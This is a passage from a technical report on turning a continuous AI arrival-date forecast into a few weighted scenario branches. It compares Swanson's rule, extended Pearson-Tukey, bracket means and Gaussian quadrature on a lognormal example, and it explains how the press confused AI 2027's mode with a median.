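# Discretizing a continuous AI arrival-date distribution into a few scenario branches

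## Why a spread of possible dates is reduced to a few branches

Discretization replaces a continuous probability distribution with a small number of values, each with its own probability. Decision analysts routinely do this for quantities such as the amount of oil in a field or the future price of oil. It can also be done with forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The arrival date is when AI first meets a stated threshold, such as being at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters use different thresholds, so their dates are comparable only when the thresholds match.

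A full forecast of AI arrival gives a probability for every year from the next one into the distant future. A planner cannot write, model or discuss a hundred cases, and in practice can handle three to five. Each of these cases is a *branch*, which consists of a date or range of dates and a *weight*, the probability assigned to the branch. The weights sum to one.

### The terms, and one example distribution

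A forecaster can draw the same distribution in two ways. The *density* is the chance of arrival per unit of time around each date, and its graph is a hump with tails. The *cumulative distribution* is the running total, the chance that AI has arrived by each date. A *quantile* is the date at which the running total reaches a given probability. AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by P10, a 50 percent chance by P50, and a 90 percent chance by P90. Oil-industry papers often reverse these labels, so their P10 is the high value.

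People who want a single number usually pick the *mode*, which is the date at which the density peaks (loosely, the most likely year), the *median*, which is P50, or the *mean*, which is the probability-weighted average of all possible dates. The *variance* and *skewness* describe the distribution's shape. The variance is the average squared difference from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures spread in years. Skewness is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, and is positive when the longer tail is on the late side. The mean, variance, standard deviation and skewness all come from the distribution's *moments*, which are the averages of the date, its square, its cube and so on.

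In a symmetric bell curve, the mode, median and mean are the same. Arrival forecasts are lopsided, because AI that has not yet arrived cannot arrive before today but may arrive very late. The *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the years until arrival follows a normal bell curve, is a convenient model for such forecasts. The median and the standard deviation of that logarithm (the *log-spread*) determine the distribution. The example distribution, which is made up for illustration and is not an actual forecast, has a median of 5 years and a log-spread of 1.

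We calculated each quantile as 5 × exp(z), where z is the matching quantile of the standard bell curve. The mode is 5 × exp(−1) and the mean is 5 × exp(1/2).

| Measure | Calculation | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| P5 | 5 × exp(−1.645) | 0.97 |
| P10 | 5 × exp(−1.282) | 1.39 |
| Mode | 5 × exp(−1) | 1.84 |
| P50 (median) | 5 × exp(0) | 5 |
| Mean | 5 × exp(0.5) | 8.24 |
| P90 | 5 × exp(1.282) | 18.0 |
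| P95 | 5 × exp(1.645) | 25.9 |

The standard deviation is 10.8 years, more than twice the median, and the skewness is 6.2. If the forecast dates from the start of January 2027, the mode falls in November 2028, the median in January 2032 and the mean in March 2035. A forecaster could truthfully give any of the three as their date, although the chance of arrival is 16 percent by the mode and 69 percent by the mean.

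### How a mode became a median in the press

This difference caused a public misunderstanding about the best-known AI scenario. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a dated story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027, with one ending in which development slows and another in which a race continues. The year 2027 was the mode of the authors' forecasts, and their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added to the foreword in November 2025.

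Scott Alexander, one of the five authors, had said much the same at the launch in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader and a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile-fast scenario, which puts its date near P20 in the notation above.

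At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years, with autonomous coding now expected in the 2030s instead of 2027 and superintelligence in 2034. Several other outlets ran similar stories. The group responded early in 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that reporters had overstated the change by comparing an old mode with new dates of a different kind, some of them medians. Some reporters had also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the model's website displayed by default, which was based on his co-author Eli Lifland's estimates.

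The group's own record allows a like-for-like comparison of forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it equates with the top-expert threshold described above. Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's went from 2031 to January 2035. By this report's calculation, which follows the group's convention that a bare year means the middle of that year, Kokotajlo's median moved by 2.5 years (2028.5 to 2030.95) and Lifland's by 3.5 years (2031.5 to 2035.0). A reader who instead starts from the year in the title, taken as 2027.5, finds a delay of 3.5 years for Kokotajlo and 7.5 for Lifland. More than half of Lifland's apparent delay comes from the different starting date.

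The reporters had some excuse. The group conceded that it had not published its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and readers can easily take a single year in a title as the forecast. The later dates also soon changed. Both men's medians moved about 1.5 years earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought that a related milestone, an AI system able to replace a company's human researchers, would probably come in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

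Some of the dates in the press were of another kind, which the AI Futures Project calls the arrival date with median parameters. A modeller gets this date by setting every input of the model to its median and running the model once. The result can differ a good deal from the median of the full distribution. Suppose arrival needs two steps in sequence, each equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. With both steps at their median of 2 years, the total is 4 years. But the nine equally likely combinations take 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the true median is 7 years (own calculation). Running a model at its median inputs is the crudest form of discretization, with a single branch for each uncertain quantity.

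### Point, bracket and weight

People use the word "scenario" for a date, for a range of dates and for the probability of that range, which causes much confusion. A branch stands for a *bracket*, a range of dates cut from the distribution, and its weight is the probability of the whole bracket. A single date, or *point*, has almost no probability of its own. In the example distribution, the chance that AI arrives on a given day five years from now is about 0.02 percent, and the chance that it arrives in the twelve months around that day is still only 8 percent (own calculation).

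In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the top-expert threshold by American presidential terms. The current term gets 28 percent, the next one 35 percent, the one after that 13 percent, and all later terms together 24 percent. A writer who gives each of these periods a story might set the second in 2030. That year would then represent the whole term, and the 35 percent would still be the probability of arrival at any time from January 2029 to January 2033.

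Ord also describes what happens when an audience takes a single date for the whole forecast. The most likely year in Kokotajlo's distribution was 2028, but the distribution gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by the end of that year. If 2028 ends without the event, Ord expects many people to call the forecast false, because most people hear a named year as a deadline. He sees a similar problem with the median, which was four years away. Listeners would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five, but the distribution gave a 10 percent chance of arrival within one year and another 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25.

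A written story is also less probable than its bracket because it is detailed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the team chose what it thought most likely on the large questions and then had to fill in particulars that were each improbable. He recalls giving perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the specific goals that the AI systems develop in the story. If a bracket has a weight of 0.35 and the story adds one independent detail with a 15 percent chance, the combination has a probability of 0.35 × 0.15, or about 5 percent (own calculation). Ten such details would bring the probability close to zero. The planner should still give the branch its full 0.35, because the story represents every way AI might arrive in those years.

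### Why so few points

One branch is too few for most decisions. For example, a research programme might be useful only if AI arrives more than four years from now, which has a 59 percent chance under the example distribution (own calculation). A planner who uses only the median or the mean will treat the programme as certain to be useful, while one who uses only the mode will treat it as useless. Ord makes this point in practical terms about Kokotajlo's presidential terms, arguing that acting as if the most likely term were the right one gives up both the hedge against early arrival and the gains available if AI arrives late.

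Analysts keep only a few branches partly because the number of paths through a decision tree grows quickly. A decision tree is a diagram in which choices and chance events alternate, and the analyst works back from the ends to find the best option at each choice. For example, a government might decide today whether to fund a programme, then choose again in some later year when it learns that AI has arrived. Each possible arrival date needs its own continuation, and each further uncertainty multiplies the number of paths. Four uncertain quantities with three branches each make 81 paths; with thirty branches each, they make 810,000 (own calculation). *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson’s (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) gives this growth as a main reason for discretizing, because large trees are hard to display and each endpoint may require running a resource-intensive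 model, such as the paper's oil reservoir simulation. For AI, the equivalent may be an economic model or a day-long tabletop exercise in which people play out the events.

Writing the scenarios takes even longer. *AI 2027* was drafted period by period to the end, discarded and written again, and then given a second ending that itself went through several versions. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The result was one arrival date with two endings. When Kokotajlo's median moved by a year, the text kept its original dates, partly because of the work needed to change them. Four branches at that level of detail would take several times as much work, and thirty would be infeasible.

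A computer can work with the whole distribution without reducing it to a few branches. In Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws a random number between 0 and 1, finds the date at which the cumulative distribution reaches that value, and repeats this thousands of times. In the example distribution, a draw of 0.90 gives 18.0 years and a draw of 0.10 gives 1.39 years. The draws together reproduce the whole distribution, including its tails. The AI Futures Project simulates its own model this way. Simulation works well when the question is numerical and the model takes little compute to run.

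Ten thousand random draws do little for a set of written scenarios, because somebody must still choose which dates get a story. Taking the first few draws would work poorly. Three random draws from the example distribution have a one in four chance of all landing on the same side of the median, and a 73 percent chance of including none beyond P90. Their average would typically miss the true mean of 8.24 years by several years, since its standard error is 10.8 / √3, or 6.2 years (own calculation). Discretization methods use equally few points, most often three, but according to Bickel and colleagues they pick the points to preserve chosen properties of the distribution, above all its moments. The best-known versions put fixed weights on fixed quantiles.

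A small set of branches can match several moments of the distribution and still be wrong about particular dates. Bickel and colleagues warn against using a tree with few branches to estimate the chance of crossing a threshold. With branches at P10, P50 and P90 of the example distribution, the latest date is 18 years away, so the chance of waiting more than 20 years is zero in the tree, whatever its weights. In the full distribution, that chance is 8 percent (own calculation). A planner who needs that figure should take it from the cumulative distribution or a simulation, and use the branches only for the scenario narratives.

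## Three-point rules that use fixed quantiles and fixed weights

The simplest discretization methods need only three dates from the forecaster. The planner reads the dates off the distribution at three fixed quantiles and gives each its published weight, which produces three branches. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, call these rules shortcuts because the same quantiles and weights apply whatever the shape of the distribution.

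Six such rules appear regularly in the literature. In all of them, the middle branch is the median, and the outer two are equally far from it in probability (P10 and P90, for example) and have equal weights. A forecast's skew therefore affects the branch dates but not the weights. Because of this symmetry, a reader who takes a rule from an oil-industry paper with reversed percentile labels will still get the right answer.

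### Two formulas for the mean

The two oldest rules began as ways to estimate the mean. Project schedulers already had a formula for this, from a technique called PERT. A planner adds the shortest possible duration of a task, four times the most likely duration, and the longest possible duration, then divides the total by six. That formula cannot be used for a quantity with no upper limit, and an AI arrival forecast usually has no last possible date.

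In 1965 the statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published a formula based on quantiles:

mean ≈ 0.185 × P5 + 0.630 × P50 + 0.185 × P95

Pearson and Tukey wanted weights that would closely approximate the mean for many common shapes, including the normal curve and several skewed families. According to Bickel and colleagues, the formula worked well except where the skew was high. Pearson and Tukey did not present the three weights as a description of the whole distribution. They estimated the standard deviation separately, either by dividing the distance from P5 to P95 by 3.25 or by using a more elaborate procedure that also needs P2.5 and P97.5.

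Roy Swanson, a geologist who had moved into exploration economics at Exxon, proposed a formula for the mean size of an oil reserve in a 1972 internal memo. It gives P10, P50 and P90 weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which he found by trial. R. E. Megill published the formula in a 1977 textbook on risk analysis and warned against using it on highly skewed lognormal distributions. In the 1984 edition, Megill reported that it underestimated the mean by about 10 percent for the ranges typical of a single drilling prospect, and by 45 percent for the much wider ranges of field sizes across a basin.

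Hurst, Brown and Swanson (2000), in *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule*, still define it as a formula for the mean and recommend it for "modestly skewed distributions", but in practice people have also applied it to more skewed ones. Rose (2003), in *'Mean' Can Mean*, applies it to a strongly skewed prospect, with quantiles of 0.15, 1.0 and 7.0 million barrels of oil equivalent, and gets a mean of about 2.5 million. However, Rose also cuts off the most extreme 1 percent at each end of the distribution. A lognormal with a log-spread of 1.5 fits the three quantiles closely, and its mean is 2.5 million with the cut and 3.1 million without it (own calculation). So the formula is right here only if the largest outcomes are impossible. A geologist may have physical grounds for such a limit, but nothing comparable rules out a very late arrival of AI.

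Megill defended the low bias by arguing that it protects a company against uncertainty. Bickel and colleagues reject this because decision makers should get unbiased estimates. With arrival dates, the same bias makes AI look closer than the forecast implies. That might seem cautious when planning for early arrival, but it undervalues any work that takes decades to produce benefits.

### 25-50-25, and three rules from the 1980s

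The 25-50-25 rule uses Swanson's three quantiles with weights of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Bickel and colleagues trace it to Jim Matheson's group at the Stanford Research Institute. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the group worked on a method that cuts a distribution into brackets and represents each by its mean. On a normal curve with brackets of 25, 50 and 25 percent, those means fall at P10.2, P50 and P89.8. Rounding the outer points to P10 and P90 gave the group a shortcut that needed no calculation. Former members founded a consultancy, Strategic Decisions Group, which trained hundreds of oil and gas professionals and spread the rule through the industry.

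Peter McNamee and John Celona described the 25-50-25 rule in a 1990 textbook, whose current edition is SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021). They meant it for the early days of an analysis, when a manager has supplied a low value, a best guess and a high value for each uncertain quantity and the analyst wants a working tree quickly. They told the reader to assess the probabilities "more carefully later on". Bickel and colleagues report that the industry has largely forgotten this advice, and that some companies now require either 25-50-25 or Swanson's rule in project valuations.

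The textbook also warns that the best guess can serve as the middle branch only if the distribution is not very asymmetric. This matters for AI forecasts because a forecaster's best guess may well be the mode, as the year in the title of *AI 2027* was. Using the example distribution's mode of 1.84 years as the middle branch of 25-50-25 would give a mean of 5.8 years, when the true mean is 8.24 (own calculation).

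In *Discrete Approximations of Probability Distributions* (1983), Miller and Rice showed that the usual methods systematically underestimate moments, and they introduced Gaussian quadrature to decision analysis as a remedy. Quadrature is easiest when the distribution belongs to a known family, but curves drawn from an expert's answers often don't. For such curves, they offered a one-step rule that puts weights of 0.248, 0.504 and 0.248 on P8.5, P50 and P91.5. This rule is so close to 25-50-25 that the consultants took it as support for their shortcut.

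The last two rules came from engineering. D'Errico and Zaino were studying tolerances, or how small variations in parts add up to variation in a finished product, and adapted an experimental-design method by Genichi Taguchi. One of their rules (1988) puts equal weights on P11, P50 and P89, whereas the equal-thirds method has outer points at P16.7 and P83.3. Their other rule puts weights of 0.167, 0.667 and 0.167 on P4.2, P50 and P95.8. It applies the three-point quadrature for a normal curve to distributions of every shape. In a 1989 follow-up, they found the second rule more accurate than the first in many situations.

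The weights in these rules are close to those that preserve the variance of a normal distribution. Suppose the outer points lie z standard deviations from the mean and each has weight w. The variance of the three branches is then 2 × w × z², in units of the true variance, so the weight that preserves the variance is 1 / (2z²), which falls as the points move outward. P10 and P90 lie 1.282 standard deviations out, which gives a weight of 0.304, almost exactly Swanson's. P5 and P95 lie 1.645 out, which gives 0.185, the weight that Pearson and Tukey chose for estimating the mean.

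| Rule | Points | Weights | Original purpose | Share of a normal curve's variance kept (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | P5, P50, P95 | 0.185, 0.630, 0.185 | Formula for the mean (1965) | 100% |
| Swanson's rule | P10, P50, P90 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Formula for mean oil reserves (1972) | 99% |
| 25-50-25 | P10, P50, P90 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | First pass at a decision tree | 82% |
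| Miller-Rice one-step | P8.5, P50, P91.5 | 0.248, 0.504, 0.248 | Branches for a curve of unknown family (1983) | 93% |
| Zaino-D'Errico, equal weights | P11, P50, P89 | one third each | Engineering tolerances (1988) | 100% |
| Zaino-D'Errico, second rule | P4.2, P50, P95.8 | 0.167, 0.667, 0.167 | Engineering tolerances (1988) | 100% |

Bickel and colleagues argue that Swanson's rule has no theoretical justification for any distribution except the normal. Hurst and colleagues offer a mathematical justification, aimed particularly at the lognormal. On the spread, the calculation above supports Bickel and colleagues, because the weight of 0.304 depends on the outer points lying equally far from the mean. In the example distribution, P10 is about 7 years before the mean and P90 is almost 10 years after it.

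### From a mean to a full set of branches

*Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (Keefer and Bodily, 1983) introduced the use of the weights in two existing formulas for the mean, one from Pearson and Tukey and one from Swanson, as the probabilities of three branches in a tree. Pearson and Tukey had not meant their weights to be used this way, and apparently neither had Swanson. Analysts at the time had good formulas for both the mean and the variance, but the two kinds put different weights on the same points. No tree could use both, because a branch can have only one probability. Keefer and Bodily called their two discretizations extended Pearson-Tukey and extended Swanson-Megill.

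They thought this would work because quantiles carry over through any value function that always rises with the arrival date. The value at the P95 date is the P95 of the value, and the same holds for every other quantile. Averaging the values on the three branches with weights of 0.185, 0.630 and 0.185 therefore gives exactly what Pearson and Tukey's formula would give for the mean of the value. That formula finds the mean accurately for distributions of many shapes, so it should also find the average value accurately for many value functions, which is most of what a decision tree has to do.

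The argument is sound as long as the formula holds, which requires modest skew. But a value function can make a distribution with little skew highly skewed.

Suppose a government sets up a monitoring office that gains one member of staff every year until AI arrives. After t years the office has used about t²/2 staff-years. Under the example distribution the expected total is 92 staff-years, but the extended Pearson-Tukey branches give 70 and Swanson's branches give 54 (own calculation). Both rules come within about 5 percent of the mean date, but they underestimate the expected staff-years by 24 and 42 percent respectively. This happens because squaring a lognormal quantity doubles its log-spread, in this case to 2, and both rules are meant for modestly skewed distributions.

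Bickel and colleagues state the problem in general form by approximating a smooth value function with a polynomial in the date, which is a sum of multiples of the date, its square, its cube and so on. The average value is then the same combination of the distribution's moments, which are the averages of those powers. A rule that gets only the mean right is therefore safe only when value changes by the same amount with every year of delay. For example, a single branch at 8.24 years matches the mean exactly but leaves out all the uncertainty.

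The branches also differ from the full distribution in a way that no choice of dates can fix. Just before the five-year mark, the example distribution gives an almost 50 percent chance that AI has arrived, while the extended Pearson-Tukey tree gives only 18.5 percent, the weight of its early branch. Keefer and Bodily calculate that this gap, the largest between tree and distribution, is 31.5 percentage points for extended Pearson-Tukey and 20 for Swanson's rule, for every continuous distribution. For 25-50-25 it is 25 points (own calculation). Extended Pearson-Tukey keeps more of the variance but has the larger gap because it puts so much weight on the middle date.

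Keefer and Bodily limited their proposal to smooth distributions with a single hump and no extreme skew, which they thought expert judgement usually produces. For highly skewed distributions, they called it imprudent to use three points even to estimate the mean and variance. Where a decision changes at some critical value, they advised drawing the full curve and choosing branches that represent the region around that value.

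### The example distribution under all six rules

For the example distribution, with its median of 5 years and log-spread of 1, the three best-known rules give these means:

- Extended Pearson-Tukey: 0.185 × 0.97 + 0.630 × 5 + 0.185 × 25.90 = 8.12 years
- Swanson's rule: 0.3 × 1.39 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 18.01 = 7.82 years
- 25-50-25: 0.25 × 1.39 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 18.01 = 7.35 years

The true mean is 8.24 years, so the shortfalls are about six weeks, five months and eleven months. Few planners would care about the first two in a forecast this uncertain.

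The variance under Swanson's rule is

0.3 × (1.39 − 7.82)² + 0.4 × (5 − 7.82)² + 0.3 × (18.01 − 7.82)² = 12.4 + 3.2 + 31.2 = 46.8

The true variance is 116.8. The rule comes within 5 percent of the true mean but underestimates the variance by 60 percent, giving a standard deviation of 6.8 years instead of 10.8. The table shows the same comparison for all six rules (own calculations). The errors for the first two rules agree with those Keefer and Bodily report for a lognormal with this log-spread.

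| Rule | Branch dates (years) | Mean | Error in mean | Variance | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | | 8.24 | | 117 | |
| Extended Pearson-Tukey | 0.97, 5, 25.9 | 8.12 | −1.5% | 74 | −37% |
| Swanson's rule | 1.39, 5, 18.0 | 7.82 | −5.1% | 47 | −60% |
| 25-50-25 | 1.39, 5, 18.0 | 7.35 | −10.8% | 40 | −66% |
| Miller-Rice one-step | 1.27, 5, 19.7 | 7.73 | −6.3% | 50 | −57% |
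| Zaino-D'Errico, equal weights | 1.47, 5, 17.0 | 7.84 | −4.9% | 44 | −62% |
| Zaino-D'Errico, second rule | 0.89, 5, 28.1 | 8.17 | −0.9% | 82 | −30% |

Swanson's late branch nearly preserves the mean but loses much of the spread. Its weight of 0.3 makes it stand for the latest 30 percent of dates, which begin 8.4 years from now and run on for many decades. Those dates average 18.8 years from now, and the branch sits at P90, which is 18.0 years, so it contributes nearly the right amount to the mean. But the tree replaces all those dates with a single one, so it loses the variance among them, which is 66 of the 117 units of variance in the full distribution (own calculation).

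The early branches differ by only seven months across the rules, from 0.89 to 1.47 years, while the late branches range from 17 to 28 years. If two teams started from the same forecast, dated January 2027, the team using Swanson's rule would set its late scenario in January 2045, and the team using extended Pearson-Tukey would set it in November 2052. The second team would also give that scenario a weight of 18.5 percent instead of 30 percent.

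### Which quantiles people can judge

On these figures, the rules with points far out in the tails look clearly better, but they require someone to estimate P5 and P95 accurately. Hammond and Bickel cite two 1980 studies, by Selvidge and by Davidson and Cooper, which reported that people assess P10 and P90 more accurately than P5 and P95, or P1 and P99. Keefer and Bodily acknowledged this difficulty and suggested Swanson's rule for analysts who consider it a major concern.

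McNamee and Celona warn in their textbook that people's distributions are usually much too narrow, because people think they know more than they do. They recommend asking how late AI could arrive, and what would have to happen for it to arrive even later, before asking for a best guess. Someone who has already named 2032 as a best guess tends to stay close to it.

A small error in P95 can cancel extended Pearson-Tukey's advantage in estimating the mean. If the forecaster puts P95 at 24.3 years instead of 25.9, the rule gives a mean of 7.82 years, the same as Swanson's rule with perfect inputs. The advantage in estimating the variance is less sensitive to this error. Extended Pearson-Tukey still gives a variance of 64, against 47 for Swanson's rule (own calculation).

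Using P10 and P90 instead of P5 and P95 helps only if people judge them more accurately. Suppose an overconfident forecaster gives a late date that is five percentage points too early, so that the stated P95 is really P90, or the stated P90 is really P85. The mean is then 6.7 years under extended Pearson-Tukey and 6.6 under Swanson's rule, about 19 percent too low in both cases (own calculation). These errors are much larger than the difference between the rules. Hammond and Bickel later compared errors in the assessed distribution with errors from the method. UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method* reports their finding that the choice of method remains important even when the distribution is inexact. The variance figures above support this finding.

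When a forecast comes from a simulation, as the AI Futures Project's does, the planner can read P5 and P95 from the output as easily as P10 and P90, so nobody has to judge them directly. They are still only as good as the inputs, which people had to judge, and an overconfident range for an input makes the simulated tails too thin. If a survey asked experts only for P10, P50 and P90, the planner can use one of the two rules built on those quantiles, or fit a curve through the three dates and read P5 and P95 from it. With a fitted curve, the outer branches depend on the curve's shape rather than on dates the experts gave.

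## Methods fitted to the shape of the distribution

Hammond and Bickel call the alternatives to the fixed three-point rules distribution-specific, because these methods use the whole curve and may pick different quantiles for different curves. A planner who has only three quantiles from a survey must therefore fit a curve before using one of these methods.

### Bracket median and bracket mean

Two of these methods cut the distribution into brackets and replace each bracket with one date. The steps are the same in both:

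1. Choose the weights, for example 25, 50 and 25 percent.
2. Read the cuts off the cumulative distribution. For these weights they are P25 and P75, which fall at 2.55 and 9.82 years in the example distribution.
3. Find the median or the mean of the dates within each bracket.
4. Give that date the probability of its bracket.

The median of a bracket is its halfway point in probability, so the three medians are P12.5, P50 and P87.5. In the example distribution these are 1.58, 5 and 15.8 years, and the tree's mean is

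0.25 × 1.58 + 0.50 × 5 + 0.25 × 15.8 = 6.85 years

The true mean is 8.24 years, so the tree's mean is 17 percent too low. The late bracket causes most of the error. Its dates start at 9.82 years and thin out over many decades, so their mean is well above their median.

Finding the bracket means takes more work. For a lognormal, the share of the overall mean that comes from dates before a given quantile is Φ(z − s), where z is the matching quantile of the standard bell curve, s is the log-spread and Φ is the bell curve's cumulative distribution. In the example, the three brackets contribute 4.7, 32.5 and 62.8 percent of the mean. Multiplying each share by 8.24 years and dividing by the bracket's probability gives the bracket means (own calculation):

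- Early: 8.24 × 0.047 / 0.25 = 1.55 years
- Middle: 8.24 × 0.325 / 0.50 = 5.36 years
- Late: 8.24 × 0.628 / 0.25 = 20.7 years

The tree's mean now exactly matches the distribution's mean of 8.24 years. The two match for any distribution with a finite mean and any choice of cuts, because the bracket averages, weighted by their probabilities, average to the overall mean. The two methods' early branches are within two weeks of each other, but their late branches are almost five years apart.

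The bracket means of a normal curve are at P10.2, P50 and P89.8, as Bickel and colleagues report. Hammond and Bickel mistakenly give them as P12.5, P50 and P87.5, which are the bracket medians.

An expert's hand-drawn curve has no formula, but SmartOrg's textbook describes a graphical method for finding its bracket means, which analysts call the equal-areas method. The analyst plots the cumulative distribution, with dates on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis, and divides the graph into three bands by drawing horizontal lines at 0.25 and 0.75. Within each band, the analyst moves a vertical line until the area between the line and the curve is the same on both sides. The date at that line is the bracket mean.

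This works because the curve gives one date at every height in the band, and the horizontal gap between the curve and the line is that date's distance from the line. When the two areas are equal, the gaps to the left and right cancel, so the line marks the band's average date. The textbook says the eye is surprisingly good at judging when the areas are equal, and Bickel found the same in practice. The late band of an arrival forecast is harder to judge because it extends past the right edge of the graph. If the graph of the example distribution stops at 30 years, an analyst who balances only the visible areas will put the late branch at 18.0 years instead of 20.7 (own calculation).

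### Why bracket means understate the variance

In *Discrete Approximations of Probability Distributions*, Miller and Rice proved that bracket means always understate the variance. Suppose a bracket contains two equally likely dates, 10 and 30 years from now. The branch goes at their mean, 20 years, which has a square of 400. The squares of the two dates average (100 + 900) / 2 = 500. The difference of 100 is the variance within the bracket, which the single branch omits.

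Replacing each bracket with its mean preserves the overall mean but understates the variance whenever a bracket contains more than one date. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function of the average. Squaring curves upward, so the square of such a bracket's mean is smaller than the average square of its dates. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, so it is also too low. By the same reasoning, bracket means understate the average of every even power and, because years until arrival are never negative, of the cube and higher odd powers.

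Replacing each bracket with its mean loses the variance within the bracket, weighted by the bracket's probability. In the example distribution, the early bracket loses 0.1, the middle one 2.0 and the late one 60.6, which is 97 percent of the total loss. The remaining variance is 54 instead of 117, or 54 percent too low. Bracket medians do worse, with a variance of 29, or 75 percent too low. We calculated these figures ourselves, and they agree with the errors that Bickel and colleagues report for a lognormal with this log-spread.

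Jensen's inequality also applies to value functions, so bracket means underestimate expected value if value curves upward with the arrival date and overestimate it if value curves downward. For the monitoring office that gains one member of staff a year, total staff-years curve upward, and the expected total is 92. Bracket means give 61 and bracket medians 38 (own calculation). Extended Pearson-Tukey gave 70, which is closer than bracket means even though bracket means get the mean date exactly right. However, a planner who uses bracket means knows the direction of the error and can treat 61 as a floor.

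### Gaussian quadrature

Bracket methods fix the weights first and then look for dates. Gaussian quadrature solves for both together, so that the branches reproduce the distribution's moments. With T for the years until arrival, three branches at x₁, x₂ and x₃ with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ must satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = average of T

w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + w₃x₃² = average of T²

and so on up to the fifth power. That makes six equations for six unknowns. With N branches there are 2N unknowns, so the tree can match the moments from zero (the weights sum to one) to 2N − 1.

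Having as many equations as unknowns does not guarantee a usable solution. The proof that one exists starts with a polynomial p of degree N, chosen so that its product with any polynomial of lower degree averages to zero over the distribution. The branches go at the N dates where p is zero. Any polynomial f of degree up to 2N − 1 can be divided by p to give f = q × p + r, where q and r both have a degree below N. The product q × p averages to zero over the full distribution because of how p was chosen, and in the tree because p is zero at every branch. That leaves only r, and N weights are enough to make the tree's average of r exact. The tree therefore gives the exact average of f, including when f is a power of T up to 2N − 1.

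The weights are also positive, as probabilities must be. For each branch, there is a polynomial of degree N − 1 that is zero at every branch except that one. Its square has degree 2N − 2, so the tree gives the square's exact average, which is positive. Only that branch contributes to the tree's average, so its weight must be positive.

For the standard normal curve, the moments from zero to five are 1, 0, 1, 0, 3 and 0. By symmetry, the branches sit at −a, 0 and a, with equal outer weights w. The second and fourth moments then require

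2wa² = 1 and 2wa⁴ = 3

Dividing the second equation by the first gives a² = 3, so a = 1.732 and w = 1/6. The branches are P4.2, P50 and P95.8, with weights of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. They match the curve's first five moments but not the sixth, which is 15 for the curve and 9 for the tree.

The solution differs for other shapes, and Bickel and colleagues tabulate several. For a uniform distribution, the branches are P11.3, P50 and P88.7, with weights of 0.278, 0.444 and 0.278. An exponential distribution describes an event that, until it happens, has the same chance of happening each year. Its branches are P34, P89.9 and P99.8, with weights of 0.711, 0.279 and 0.010. Because the distribution is skewed, the last branch is far into the tail and has almost no weight.

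The example distribution is more skewed than the exponential, and its exact solution is stranger (own calculation):

| Branch date | Weight |
|---|---|
| 6.1 years | 0.961 |
| 61 years | 0.039 |
| 610 years | about 1 in 100,000 |

These branches match the mean, variance and skewness exactly, but they are useless as a set of scenarios because the earliest one comes after the median. No branch represents the half of the distribution in which AI arrives within five years. Much of this is due to the fifth moment, which comes mostly from arrival dates around 5 × exp(5), or 742, years away. Hammond and Bickel call quadrature the "gold standard" because it can match as many moments as the analyst wants. That is a good reason to use it for calculations, but a poor one if somebody has to write a story for each branch.

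A planner might try to avoid such dates by keeping P10, P50 and P90 and solving only for the weights. Bickel and colleagues find that weights of 0.465, 0.175 and 0.360 match the mean and variance of the exponential distribution, but that for lognormals with even modest skew a solution usually does not exist. The example distribution has no solution because its variance is 117, while branches between 1.39 and 18.0 years with a mean of 8.24 can have a variance of at most (18.0 − 8.24) × (8.24 − 1.39), or about 67 (own calculation).

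For this log-spread, Bickel and colleagues offer a four-point set instead, with weights of 0.436 on P10, 0.274 on the mode, 0.017 on the median and 0.272 on P95. It reproduces the mean and variance, but it implies a 71 percent chance that AI arrives within two years, compared with 18 percent in the full distribution (own calculation).

Quadrature also requires finite moments, and three branches need five of them. A forecast with some probability that AI never arrives does not have a finite mean. Finite moments can also be very hard to estimate. The usual method is to fit a curve to the expert's answers and take the moments from the curve. Reilly (2002) tested this and found that the higher moments could be wrong by more than 100 percent even when the fitted cumulative distribution was within one percentage point of the true one everywhere. The same can happen to the variance of an arrival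 forecast. Moving 0.5 percent of the example distribution's probability to a date 200 years away raises the variance from 117 to 299 (own calculation), but changes no point on the cumulative distribution by more than half a percentage point, a difference too small for any expert to judge.

Moment matching is most useful when the arrival date is one of several uncertain inputs to a numerical model. Smith's *Moment methods for decision analysis* (1993) proposes discretizing each input in a way that accurately reproduces its moments, then computing the moments of the result from those inputs. The analyst can summarize the result by its moments without interpreting individual branches.

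### Optimal quantization

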